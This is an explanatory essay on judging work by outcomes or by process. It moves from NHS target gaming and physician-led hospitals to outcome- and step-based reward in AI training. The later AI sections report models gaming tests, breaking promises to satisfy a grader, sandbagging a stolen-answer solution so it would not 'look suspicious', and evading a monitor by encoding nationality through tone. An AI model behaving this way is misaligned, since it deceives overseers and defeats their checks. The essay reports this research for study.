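### Why ministers find gaming hard to spot

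A statistician who knows no medicine can find a spike at eight minutes in ambulance response times, but it is harder to know what the spike means, or where to look when there isn't one. Bevan and Hood point out that a government that sees only that a hospital has met its target can't tell whether the hospital is doing well at everything, neglecting work that nobody measures, meeting the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or falsifying the data.

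Someone usually has to know the work to tell these apart. A minister may suspect that unmeasured care has got worse, but it takes someone who knows eye disease to think of counting delayed follow-up appointments. One New Zealand hospital recorded 24 percent of its emergency patients as staying for less than 15 minutes, and an official reading only the totals would think the department was very fast. But family doctors had referred many of these patients, and the hospital sent them straight to a short-stay unit. This is legitimate care, but Tenbensel and colleagues count it as gaming because the emergency staff never looked after these patients.

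Tenbensel and colleagues attribute high levels of gaming more to the strategies of senior hospital managers than to frontline staff, although the people who know the work best may also manipulate the figures.

Besides not knowing how the work is done, governments have little reason to check the figures they receive. A minister who has promised shorter waits needs favourable figures as much as a hospital manager does. Bevan and Hood found that English hospitals had many inspectors and auditors, but nobody systematically checked the data behind the star ratings. Power had described auditors who spent their time on records, but these auditors had mostly not checked whether the most important records were true. When auditors did make spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three.

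### Later evidence on deaths

Later research on the four-hour limit makes the targets look better than they did in 2006. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that the limit shortened visits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and cut deaths among them by 14 percent. A 2019 version of the paper specifies that these are deaths within 30 days. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, reports that the risk of death within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 percent, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

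The limit took effect in all English hospitals at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected hospitals for comparison. Instead, they estimated how waits would have been distributed without the limit, and treated the extra patients in the spike just before four hours as people who would otherwise have left later. This works only if these patients were similar to the rest in other ways. The records support that, but doctors may have chosen these patients for unrecorded reasons. If staff falsified some departure times, the estimate of 21 minutes is too high.

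The limit did distort medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, some apparently just to meet the limit, and government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 percent. The researchers think that the shorter waits, not the extra admissions, saved lives, but they acknowledge on VoxEU that their evidence for this is not causal.

By 2022, NHS England was planning to abolish the four-hour target, which critics called arbitrary. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) argued for keeping it, because admitted patients who wait much longer than four hours are more likely to die. The choice of four hours may well be arbitrary, but if patients do better the sooner they leave the department, a limit of three and a half or five hours would also have helped some of them.

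## What changes when the supervisor knows the work

The ministers who set waiting time targets could not judge a surgical operation, but some people who run hospitals can. If supervisors judge work by its results because they don't know how it is done, supervisors who do know should control it differently, and the work should probably go better. Researchers have mostly tested whether the work goes better, because it is easier to find out how good a hospital is than how its chief executive controls the staff.

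### Hospitals led by physicians

Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, traced the careers of the chief executives of the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals for each of cancer, digestive disorders and heart treatment. Some hospitals were on more than one list. Physicians led 51 of the hospitals on the cancer list, 34 on the digestive list and 37 on the heart list. Nationally, they led only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals.

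Within each list, physician-led hospitals scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point index of quality, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. For cancer, they averaged 31.6 and the other hospitals averaged 23.6, and the chief executive's background explained 9 percent of the variance in scores. The scores of physician-led hospitals were also much more spread out (a standard deviation of 16.3, against 4.2), which suggests that a few outstanding hospitals raised the average. Goodall checked for this by using ranks instead of scores, and then by dropping every hospital that appeared on more than one list. Physician leadership was still linked to higher quality both times.

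The cause of the link is less clear. Goodall acknowledges that top hospitals may be more likely to look for physicians to lead them, but argues that their choice is still interesting because they have the most candidates. The index also includes the hospital's reputation among physicians, who may think better of a hospital that another physician runs. And a medical degree is only a rough sign of process knowledge. A chief executive who trained as a heart surgeon may know little about treating cancer, and Goodall had no consistent record of how long each chief executive had practiced.

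Later evidence is mixed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* describes a comparison of 190 randomly selected hospitals, half of which had physician chief executives. After allowing for 13 other characteristics, the researcher found no strong evidence that physicians did better on bloodstream infections, deaths after heart attacks, readmissions for pneumonia or two measures of profitability. These measures are closer to what happens to patients than a magazine ranking is, though they cover only one year. There is little other evidence. *Physicians as leaders* (2023), a systematic review, began with 3,537 studies and kept 12.

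### Workers whose boss could do their job

A hospital's chief executive directly supervises little of its work. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) studies immediate supervisors, using surveys of workers about their boss and how much they liked their job. Workers in one British survey answered the question "Could your supervisor do your job if you were away?", which is close to asking whether the supervisor has process knowledge.

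The table compares the most favorable answer to each question with the least favorable. The last column shows the difference in job satisfaction in approximate standard deviations. The panel's standard deviation is assumed to be the same as that of the other American sample.

| What the worker reported | Sample | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| The boss rose through the company, started it or owns it | About 6,000 young Americans, 1990 | 0.07 |
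| The boss could do the worker's job | About 1,600 British workers, 2000 | 0.35 |
| The boss knows their own job well | The same British workers | 0.8 |
| The boss is competent (changes over time for workers who stayed in the same job) | American panel, 1979 to 1988 | 0.5 |

The effect is smallest for the most factual question, which is whether the boss came up through the company. Workers can usually answer that without thinking about whether they like the boss. Competence is much more a matter of opinion, and a worker who has fallen out with a supervisor may rate both the supervisor and the job poorly.

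A boss's ability to do the worker's job also matters less once the researchers account for the boss's general competence. When Artz and colleagues put both British questions into one equation, the coefficient for "could do your job" fell from about 0.13 to 0.055, while the coefficient for "knows their own job" fell only from 0.305 to 0.279. Workers seem to value bosses who are good at their own job, and knowing the workers' job is probably only part of that.

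The panel is the best evidence of cause because it compares the same worker's answers in different years, so the result can't come from some workers being cheerful and liking every boss and every job. When Artz and colleagues kept only workers who stayed in the same job and workplace, the link was still there, at about half its size in the full sample. But a worker's opinion of a supervisor can change even if the supervisor hasn't, and supervisors were not assigned at random.

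Artz and colleagues suggest why an expert supervisor might help. In their model, a supervisor and a worker produce something together and share the proceeds. An inexpert supervisor can see what the worker does but does not understand it, so each does what is best for themselves, given what the other is doing. Suppose output is the sum of their efforts, each gets half of it, and an effort of e costs the person making it e²/2. Each then chooses an effort of ½, so output is 1 and each is left with ½ − ⅛ = 0.375. If both had chosen an effort of 1, output would have been 2 and each would have been left with 1 − ½ = 0.5.

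The model assumes that an expert supervisor knows the work and the worker well enough to lead the two of them to the better arrangement, and Artz and colleagues say their data can't test this assumption. In this example, even an inexpert boss could propose that both work harder. Expertise would matter more if the two had to change how they divided the work. There is slight evidence for this in the data, since workers who rated their supervisor as more competent were also more likely to say they got the chance to do what they do best.

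The 1975 department store survey also found that control was associated with low satisfaction only when employees thought their supervisor was unfair or lacked expertise. But employees who resent being told what to do may conclude for that reason that their supervisor doesn't know the job.

### How knowledgeable managers control the work

None of this shows that expert supervisors use different controls. *Information Systems Projects and Individual Developer Outcomes* (2018) comes closer, with data on 1,230 software developers in 130 teams under 20 project managers. Managers who knew more about the project made more use of process controls, which are close to behavior control. Developers on technically risky projects performed worse and had more stress, but less so under these managers, and the process controls accounted for the difference.

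We would expect this sequence if process knowledge makes behavior control both possible and useful, and it agrees with Kirsch's finding that sponsors who understood software used more behavior control. However, the sample size that matters most here is the 20 managers, because each has only one level of knowledge, however many developers they supervise. With 20 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.44 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. More knowledgeable managers may also have worked for companies that already had good procedures.

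The other half of the prediction is that managers who know the work should rely less on results. The project managers' use of process controls is not evidence of this, and one piece of evidence from hospitals suggests that managers who know the work may measure results at least as much as others do. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Profiles in Success* cites research by the consultancy McKinsey in which hospitals with more physician leadership scored higher on performance management, which usually includes setting targets and tracking results. The association trains physicians to be executives, so it has an interest in the finding, but it has no obvious reason to invent this particular detail.

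### Answering for the method or for the result

Experimenters would find it hard to randomly assign people to expert or inexpert bosses, but they can easily randomize what people must answer for. Psychologists compare process accountability, where people expect to justify how they reached a judgement, with outcome accountability, where they answer only for whether it was right.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Some expected an interview about how they made their judgements, while others could earn a bonus for accuracy. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that those who expected to explain their method gave better calibrated probabilities, meaning that the things they called 70 percent likely came closer to being true 70 percent of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's explanation was that a demand for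 accuracy adds pressure but no guidance on how to be accurate.

Patil and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to real organizations, for two reasons. In most of the experiments, people did not know which methods the evaluator would approve of, so the safest course was to think carefully and consider every side. Employees usually do know, so a doctor who has to justify a treatment to a hospital committee, for example, can point to the standard procedure, whether or not it suited the patient. The experimenters may also have unintentionally treated the two groups differently, since an interview suggests that someone is interested in your reasoning and a cash bonus does not.

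The benefit also depends on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Having to explain their method helped people with simple tasks, but not with complex ones in which the clues had to be read in combination. For example, a buyer can easily explain that cheap dresses sell better than expensive ones and plain ones better than patterned ones, but it is harder to explain why a particular pattern is worth a particular price. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no effect.

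The largest of these experiments ran for ten months in 2014 and 2015, as part of a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored. The 1,850 forecasters gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile test, and could update them as often as they liked. The organizers trained everyone in the same methods, then randomly chose what to judge them on:

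- Some forecasters answered only for accuracy.
- Others answered only for their method. Half of their score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in the previous three years, such as forecasting often and reading linked news stories. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated their written reasoning.
- A third group answered for both, with equal weight.

The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

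(p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores 2. The averaged forecasts of the people who answered for accuracy scored 0.28, those of the mixed group 0.30, and those of the people who answered for their method 0.33. A score of 0.28 is what someone would get for giving the right answer a probability of about 63 percent, and 0.33 corresponds to about 59 percent. The gap was small at first and grew over the season.

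This result counts against the view that supervisors judge results only because they don't know the process. The organizers had three years of data on which habits went with accuracy, more than almost any manager has, and they still got slightly better forecasts by judging results. The methods were sound, since forecasters in every group who reported using them were more accurate. But a forecaster who looks up how often similar events have happened because they want the answer may do it better than one who does it for the score.

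The tournament also suited outcome accountability unusually well. Every question had a clear answer, there were more than 130 of them, and forecasters learned a result about three times a month. A surgeon who tries a new operation four times a year gets far less feedback. Where luck plays a bigger part, neither kind of accountability may help much. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports experiments in which accountability generally did not improve judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

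Process accountability therefore seems most useful when people already know a method that works and the task is simple enough to explain. Outcome accountability does better when conditions change and results are frequent and clear. In that second situation, a supervisor who can't judge a method is at less of a disadvantage, if the workers know enough to learn from the results.

### Rating a decision by how it turned out

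A supervisor who knows exactly why someone made a decision may still judge it by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), averaging 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

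The physician knew the same odds in both versions, so the thinking was equally good. Across all matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful decision higher 44 percent of the time and the failed one higher 9 percent of the time. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have counted, seven said no, though all seven had let it affect their ratings.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey had 40 other people rate choices about simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man chose an 80 percent chance of $300 over a certain $200. People rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also took account of what would have happened if he had chosen differently. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3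 if it would have won.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 when the patient had made the decision himself. These effects are larger than those in the original study, probably in part because nobody could remember and repeat a rating from the other version.

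Most people in the replication thought the outcome should count. The 44 who said it should not still showed the bias, by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1.

These were students and online volunteers, not supervisors. Aiyer and colleagues mention research suggesting that the bias is weaker among senior people, but they also cite a 2015 study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss even when it was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. Coaches know the work as well as any supervisor does, so some judging by results is a habit that persists even when people know how the work is done.

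For a supervisor who does not know the work, the same habit can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is evidence about what the decision maker knew, and that a judge with little other information may have to use it. Suppose that half of all surgeons are careful and lose 8 percent of their patients, while the other half are careless and lose 16 percent. A hospital manager who can't tell them apart sees one patient die. The probability that the surgeon is careful falls from 50 percent to

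0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16) = 33 percent

If the patient lives, the manager's confidence rises only to 52 percent, and it takes ten survivors in a row to bring it to 71 percent. The manager does learn from results, but slowly, and one death shouldn't settle the matter. A surgeon who reviews that death and finds that the decision was sound, given what anyone could have known, has no reason to think less of it.

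### Supervisors who cannot become experts

Most supervisors who don't know the work can't spend years learning it, so they have to borrow someone else's knowledge. One way is to have an expert inspect a sample of the work closely. If a share f of the work is faulty and the expert recognizes every fault, the chance that a random sample of n pieces contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An inspector who checks 20 pieces of work has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one faulty piece if one in 20 is faulty, but only an 18 percent chance if one in 100 is. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that rare, the inspector would have to check about 300 pieces. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common bad habits, but it can't be relied on to prevent a rare disaster. The sample also has to be random and unannounced, or workers will prepare for it, as some English hospitals did by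 bringing in extra staff for the week of the inspection. Because of outcome bias, the inspector should ideally rate each decision before finding out how it turned out.

Another way is to let workers review one another, as scientists and doctors do. This takes little of the supervisor's time, and peers know what normal work looks like. But they may protect their friends or mark down their rivals, and they share the habits of their trade. They can also be too impressed by a good explanation. In the forecasting tournament, the raters came from a separate group and did not compete with the people they rated. Reading a comment led them to change their own forecast 10.6 percent of the time if its writer was held accountable for method, and 8.2 percent of the time if its writer was held accountable for accuracy. Accountability for method made writers more persuasive but did not make their advice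 better, since the forecasts that raters changed improved by about the same amount in either case.

The most direct solution is to hire someone who knows the work to supervise it. The dress shop's owner could pay a retired buyer to sit at the showings, and a hospital board could appoint a physician as chief executive. But the owner doesn't know enough about buying to tell whether the retired buyer's advice is good either. The owner could hire a second expert to check the first, but then somebody would have to check the second.

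Each further expert costs money, so an owner has to stop hiring them at some point. Two experts who report separately can help, because a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. Their agreement is less informative, since they may have learned the same mistakes from the same people. The owner could also test the retired buyer with a few collections from past seasons whose sales the owner knows but the retired buyer doesn't.

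Or the owner can ask the retired buyer to predict, before the season, whether each of 20 new dresses will sell better or worse than average, and then count how many predictions were right. Someone guessing would get 14 or more right about 6 percent of the time, so a good score over two or three seasons would be fairly convincing. The owner can do this without knowing anything about dresses, but it means judging the expert by results, with the same delay and the same exposure to luck as before. An owner who doesn't want to wait that long has to choose someone with the right training and a good reputation in the trade, and trust them.

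## Training AI systems on answers or on steps

A company that trains an AI system also has to decide whether to judge how the system works or what it produces. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one small piece at a time. It picks each piece partly at random, so its attempts at the same problem can differ. In reinforcement learning, the company gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

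Developers who use outcome-based reward score only the model's final answer or result, much as in output control. Step-based supervision is closer to behavior control, because developers train the model on judgements of its intermediate steps.

A formula used by the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much, and how little, a model can learn from final answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training adjusts it according to each attempt's advantage:

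advantage = (score − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts reach the right answer and score 1, while the rest score 0. A right attempt then has an advantage of 1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. Training makes the whole text of a right attempt more likely, including any mistakes that happened not to matter, and the whole text of a wrong attempt less likely, even if nine of its ten steps were good. If all 16 attempts fail, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

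### Right answers with wrong steps

In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. One version of their model learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

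| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two versions got almost the same number of answers right, but the version that learned from final answers used faulty reasoning to reach them more often. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and correctly answered 12.

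The figures for faulty steps are rough, because two people judged each solution and often disagreed. If a step counts as faulty only when both say so, the rate is 7.9 percent for the version that learned from final answers and 4.8 percent for the version that learned from steps. If one person's objection is enough, the rates are 31.7 and 18.0 percent. The version that learned from final answers does worse by either count. Judging steps was evidently not easy, even in school arithmetic.

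Final answers were much easier to supply, since each took one to four tokens (the small pieces of text that the model reads), whereas a worked solution took hundreds. Uesato and colleagues concluded that final answers are good enough if the developer cares only about whether the model's answer is right.

They also trained separate models, or checkers, to score solutions. One checker learned only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Yet its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, and with the correctness of the final answers only 77 percent of the time. Recognizing a bad step was probably easier for the checker than working out the answer. When the researchers trained a model on such a checker's scores instead of directly on final answers, the share of right answers with faulty steps fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

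So judging results can sometimes teach a system to judge the process. But mathematics is a favorable case, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues point out that a system aiming to satisfy its users may get better ratings by manipulating them.

They also made a point close to Ouchi's about the boutique. A developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring how much power and area each design uses. To judge the system's steps, the developer would need detailed expert knowledge of chip design. They advised judging results when a reliable and complete measure exists, and otherwise judging steps. A developer who can do neither would have to improve people's understanding, for example with help from other AI systems.

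### Marking steps in harder problems

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model and competition mathematics. They hired people to mark each step of the model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. They used these marks to train a checker, not the model that solved the problems. The model attempted each problem many times, and the checker picked the one it scored highest.

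The checker estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities. If every step in a ten-step solution has an estimated 98 percent chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If the estimate for one of those steps is only 30 percent, the score falls to about 0.25.

With this checker, the system solved 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen before, it got 72.9 percent right. It got 63.8 percent with a checker trained on final answers, and 61.3 percent by taking the model's most common answer. In calculus, chemistry and physics, using the checker trained on final answers did worse than taking the most common answer.

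The two checkers had learned from different collections of solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of training on steps. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller checkers on identical solutions, which the large step checker marked in place of people. The checkers trained on steps did better at every amount of data. The researchers think the 2022 study found little difference in final answers because it used much less step-by-step feedback.

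Their explanation is that feedback on steps shows where a solution went wrong. This matters most on hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails. The information in a message, in bits, is log₂(1/p), where p is the message's prior probability. If 95 percent of attempts fail, learning that one has failed provides only 0.07 bits. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, learning which one provides another 3.3 bits. The shop owner likewise can't tell from a season of heavy markdowns where the mistake was made.

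Giving this feedback required people who knew the work. Before most of the marking began, each marker had to pass a 30-problem test by agreeing with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time. The markers could also see the right final answer, which helped them when they had misunderstood a problem. Seeing the answer carries some risk of outcome bias, since a marker who knows that a solution ends in the wrong answer may look harder for something to object to.

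### Why outcome-based reward spread

The 2023 results made step-based supervision look safer and more effective, but in 2025 DeepSeek showed how much a model could improve without it. The company took a model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for right answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. A program checked mathematical answers against the correct ones and ran tests on code. The model's share of right answers on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for doing so.

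DeepSeek had tried scoring steps and gave three reasons for dropping it:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is right. AI models may not mark steps well enough, and people can't mark enough of them.
- A model in training can learn to exploit a checker's mistakes, so the developer has to keep retraining the checker.

The company also found that scoring steps brought too little benefit to justify the extra computing, but it did not claim that the method could never work.

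The difficulty of judging steps only partly resembles a supervisor's lack of process knowledge, because even a developer who understood every step would have a good reason to score answers. OpenAI's markers had shown that people could judge steps in competition mathematics, but DeepSeek would have needed an enormous number of judgements. Suppose that a model makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and that each attempt has 20 steps. That is 32 million steps, 40 times as many as OpenAI's markers had judged. At 30 seconds a step, the work would take about 270,000 hours. A program can check the 1.6 million final answers with very little computing.

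The worry about exploitation has little to do with process knowledge either. DeepSeek had this worry about scores that come from another model's judgement, whether of steps or of answers, so it also avoided trained checkers of final answers in this experiment.

*DeepSeek-R1* also makes an argument closer to Prendergast's model of pay, in which a supervisor lets a worker who knows the work better choose the method. DeepSeek suggests that solutions written by people are not always the best for a model to learn from, because people often leave out the steps where they reconsider and check. A model that has to imitate these solutions may never find a better method.

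Judging only answers made the model's reasoning harder to follow. It mixed languages and was difficult to read, so someone could see every word and still not understand it. DeepSeek then gave the model a few thousand readable examples before further training. A revised version of the paper reports that this step cut the competition score from 77.9 to 59.0 percent, and that later stages raised it to 79.8 percent. DeepSeek blames the fall on the small number of examples, so making reasoning readable may not lower scores in general.

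DeepSeek used human annotation and kept reward-based training short for writing and other tasks that had no reliable automatic score. Outcome-based reward therefore spread first where answers were easy to check. This fits the software surveys, in which supervisors used more output control when they could measure outputs.

### Step-based supervision since 2025

Researchers have kept working on scoring steps and have run into several of the problems DeepSeek described. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step checkers typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard collections. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that step checkers help models learn faster, but warns against using them as the main source of reward, because models can learn to exploit their quirks.

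AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or searching the web. These actions are harder to judge than the steps of a mathematical solution. A mathematician can say whether an equation follows from the one before, but it is less clear whether an agent was right to open a particular file. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers have to estimate the value of such an action from the eventual outcome.

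One way to judge a single action by its results is to let the model continue many times from just before the action and many times from just after it. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from before the action and only 1 of 8 succeeds from after it, the action was probably a mistake. The developer can conclude this without understanding the action. But the estimate depends on how the developer measures success, so an action that helps the model cheat will also look good.

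*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes using a program to check a step against fixed rules about the kind of input and output it should have. For example, the program can confirm that a step meant to produce a list of dates has produced one. This check is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute, but a list in the right form can still contain the wrong dates.

Other researchers try to improve step checking with outcome-based reward. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a checker writes out its reasoning about a solution and is rewarded only for judging the outcome correctly, but it also gets better at judging the steps. This agrees with what Uesato and colleagues found in 2022, and the paper similarly argues that a checker that reasons correctly about the steps is more likely to predict the outcome.

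Step checking has also spread from mathematics to science and medicine. *BioPRM* (2026) extends it to biological protocols, the written instructions for laboratory work. A checker that finds a fault in a protocol could prevent a failed experiment, so judging steps may be more useful for protocols than in mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. But someone who knows the laboratory work still has to supply or verify the judgements the checker learns from.

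### What a model learns about its grader

A developer who rewards results may also teach a model to pay attention to whoever or whatever gives the reward. Researchers call the automated process that scores a model's work the grader. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In reward hacking, the model gets a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. In reward-seeking, it works out what will earn a high reward and acts on that.

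Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A coding model may consider cheating on its tests, reason that the grader would notice, and solve the problem properly. This model is seeking reward without hacking, and the developer sees nothing wrong with the result.

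Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want. They took copies of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task but company leaders prefer honesty, and another on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

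| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

What the model had learned about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points earlier in training and 78 later. The later version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions would conclude that training had made it more honest.

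The same pattern appeared with harmless preferences, such as which of two code styles to use. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the trend varied between tasks. Its preferences changed less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that the model had just become more responsive to documents in general.

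Reading the model's written reasoning would have caught only some of this. In separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in about 30 percent of cases but acted to satisfy it in about 40 percent. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

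In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training by reward, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seeking. The amount of training or the choice of tasks may matter.

Models may learn to cheat even when nobody encourages them to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four sets of tasks with built-in loopholes, such as using a score that only partly reflects the goal or letting the model evaluate itself. Models often found and used the loopholes without being told to. Similarly, in the several-task model of pay, a worker moves effort toward whatever the employer measures.

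### Why traits spread during training

Training by reward can make a habit more common even if the reward never mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

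Suppose a model thinks about the grader in half of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 70 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the average reward is 0.6, so the share of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader rises by 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8 percentage points, to 58 percent in one round. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 97 percent after ten rounds. Real training methods are more complicated, but in a simulation in the paper, traits also spread when they were associated with high reward and declined when they were associated with low reward.

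Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

If a model trains on only one kind of task, a trick that raises its score on that task by 0.2 helps more than a general habit that raises it by 0.05. If the model trains equally on 20 kinds of task, the trick raises the average score by only 0.01, while the habit still raises it by 0.05. The habit raises the average more once there are more than four kinds of task. Trying to understand a problem properly is also a general habit, so varied training can encourage good habits for the same reason.

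*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. Neither result shows that reward-seeking will become dominant in a particular system, because that depends on how much it helps. It would help less if doing the task well were always the easiest way to satisfy the grader.

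### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

Scoring each step is not enough to stop a model from cheating over several steps. In ordinary training by reward, an early step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to take a step that looks harmless but makes a high score easier to get later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this credit. For each action, their two training objectives are:

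- ordinary training: reward now + all expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval on how useful the action seems for what comes next, without waiting to see what happens. A model has nothing to gain from preparing a trick unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer, so the overseer does not have to recognize cheating.

The simplest test was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The program earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move, and the game ended when the camera saw a box go in. Pushing in one box, as intended, would earn 0.9 if it took 10 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in both would earn 1.75 if it took 25. The program learned to block the camera under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

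In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for code and then wrote the code. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on proper tests the researchers had withheld. Under MONA, the measured score was lower and the code was better.

In the most striking test, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide each one from the rewritten version alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise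 identical Welsh applicant, and then rejected the English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA version's did not change.

In all these tests, the ordinary and MONA versions received the same rewards for individual steps. Their results differed because only ordinary training let later rewards influence how the model learned to take earlier steps.

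MONA resembles behavior control and has similar limits. If the overseer can't tell which actions are useful, the model will not learn to take them. When the researchers added errors to the approval in the grid test, the program did the task less reliably. But approval does not have to be perfect, since letting the program take account of a few later rewards restored its performance, and with the right number of these rewards it still did not cheat.

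The loss could be larger where AI systems know far more than their overseers. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so Farquhar and colleagues think a version trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. In early 2025, they thought existing systems probably did not need MONA.

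An overseer might try to make up for missing knowledge by looking at results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and basing approval on the copy's decision. The cheating came back because the model learned to write in a tone that influenced the copy. The same problem could arise when developers estimate the value of an agent's steps from their outcomes, as they now often do. MONA also can't stop a model from cheating in a single step, for example by writing code that just returns the expected test answers.

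### Critics and debates for a judge who knows less

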